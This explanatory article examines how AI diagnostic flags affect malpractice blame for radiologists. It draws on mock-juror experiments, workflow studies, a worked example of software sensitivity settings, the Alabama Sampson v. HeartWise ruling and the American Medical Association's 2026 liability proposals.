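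In a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues tested whether people would blame a radiologist for a miss. Members of the public acted as jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to one of five versions of the story. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie gives the results.

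| Version of the story | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, FOR of 1% disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, FDR of 50% disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who missed a finding that the AI had correctly flagged looked worse than those who had no AI, by 17 points in one case and 13 or 14 in the other. When the AI missed the finding too, the radiologist was not significantly protected. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, it reduced blame by only about 6 and 7 points, and with roughly 136 people per version, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

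In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein thinks people assume that AI "gets everything perfect" and are more sympathetic once they learn that it doesn't. That fits the FDR result, but the FOR result has another possible explanation. If the AI misses disease in only 1% of the scans it leaves unflagged, jurors may conclude that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

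The participants' sympathy is also a little odd, because an FDR of 50% means that a flagged patient has an even chance of a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. A plaintiff's lawyer could make that point, but the participants didn't hear arguments from lawyers.

### One reading or two

The same group then tested whether reading the scan first without AI affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient who went to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the result.

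Among participants told about a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told about two readings. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both cases. Carey notes that 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, but the 56.3% comes from the earlier experiment, which had different participants.

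The radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions, so Carey's other suggestion, that jurors punished radiologists who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, can't be right. Jurors may have valued the independent first opinion, or simply that someone looked twice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no version had two readings with AI. It also didn't test a case where the AI missed a bleed.

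In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability that each practice must weigh for itself. In the veterinary experiment, participants who gave an opinion first rejected 35% of flags, compared with 29% in the other group. A workflow that makes it easier to defend overruling a flag may therefore also lead to more flags being overruled.

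### The incentive not to overrule

A sensitive setting makes the problem worse for the radiologist. In the earlier example, Aidoc's aortic dissection software reads 10,000 scans, and 2.5% of them show a dissection. Suppose that at any setting a radiologist misses 5% of dissections and wrongly accepts 5% of false flags.

| | Most specific setting | Most sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overruled | About 224 | About 1,104 |
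| Dissections among them | About 11 | About 12 |
| Chance that an overruled flag was right | 1 in 21 | 1 in 92 |
| FDR | 51% | 83% |

The number of overruled flags that could end up in court hardly changes, but the radiologist has to overrule the software five times as often, without knowing which dozen of those decisions will turn out to be wrong. Ordering another test is legally safer, even when the radiologist is fairly sure the flag is false. Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the burden then falls on patients, who face follow-up tests and anxiety, and on everyone who pays for health care.

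The setting also affects what the record shows when a radiologist misses a finding. About 23 of the 250 dissections are flagged at the most sensitive setting but not at the most specific one. If a radiologist misses one of these, the record shows either that the AI flagged it or that the AI missed it too, depending on a choice of setting the radiologist may know nothing about. In the brain bleed experiment, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it.

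Disclosing the FDR could make the first kind of record less damaging to the radiologist. A jury told that 83% of flags were false at the hospital's setting can see that overruling flags was a normal part of the job. Nobody seems to have tested whether jurors respond more strongly to 83% than to 50%. The chance that an overruled flag was right, 1 in 92 in this example, would describe the radiologist's decision better, but a hospital could calculate it only by following up patients whose flags its radiologists had dismissed.

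Keeping AI results in the patient's file may even change how radiologists read. In a small 2023 experiment with chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues found that wrong AI results misled radiologists less when the radiologists believed the results would be deleted from the file rather than kept. Deleting the results would be a poor solution, though, because a hospital needs them to check whether its threshold still works.

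*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of pulmonary embolism software, found that radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply in the first two years after installation and then levelled off. Radiologists still differed widely in how often they disagreed with it after five years. The study offers automation bias and justified trust as possible explanations, but fear of blame would produce the same pattern.

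### What courts have decided

Mock jurors' opinions are not case law. The participants read a short account of a case, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses, sees the images and deliberates. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, according to Penn State. The experiments may be most useful for predicting settlements, since lawyers negotiate based on what they think a jury would do.

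*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports few legal precedents in radiology. No court appears to have ruled on whether a radiologist who overrules a correct AI flag breaches the standard of care, or whether a jury should hear the software's error rates.

One ruling that comes up in this debate concerns heart screening software. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that an Alabama developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The 2023 judgment, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), is more mixed than that account suggests.

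Joshua Sampson, aged 29, had his heart tested because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic used HeartWise's program, which labelled each measurement normal or abnormal, and it labelled his ultrasound measurements normal. He died of a heart condition a few weeks later. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. Alabama's Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise but revived a fraud claim over how the company had described its program. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the doctors had been negligent.

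The case offers radiologists little guidance, because the software applied screening rules to measurements rather than analysing images, and nobody overruled a flag. If anything, it resembles a case in which a patient goes home because the software found nothing.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a product. Such laws would mainly help doctors who followed bad advice from an AI product, and it isn't clear that they would cover a radiologist who rejected a correct AI result, whom the mock jurors judged most harshly.

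The association also wants AI companies to disclose performance data. In a lawsuit over an AI flag that a radiologist overruled, the hospital would need both these general figures and a record of the operating point in use on the day of the scan.
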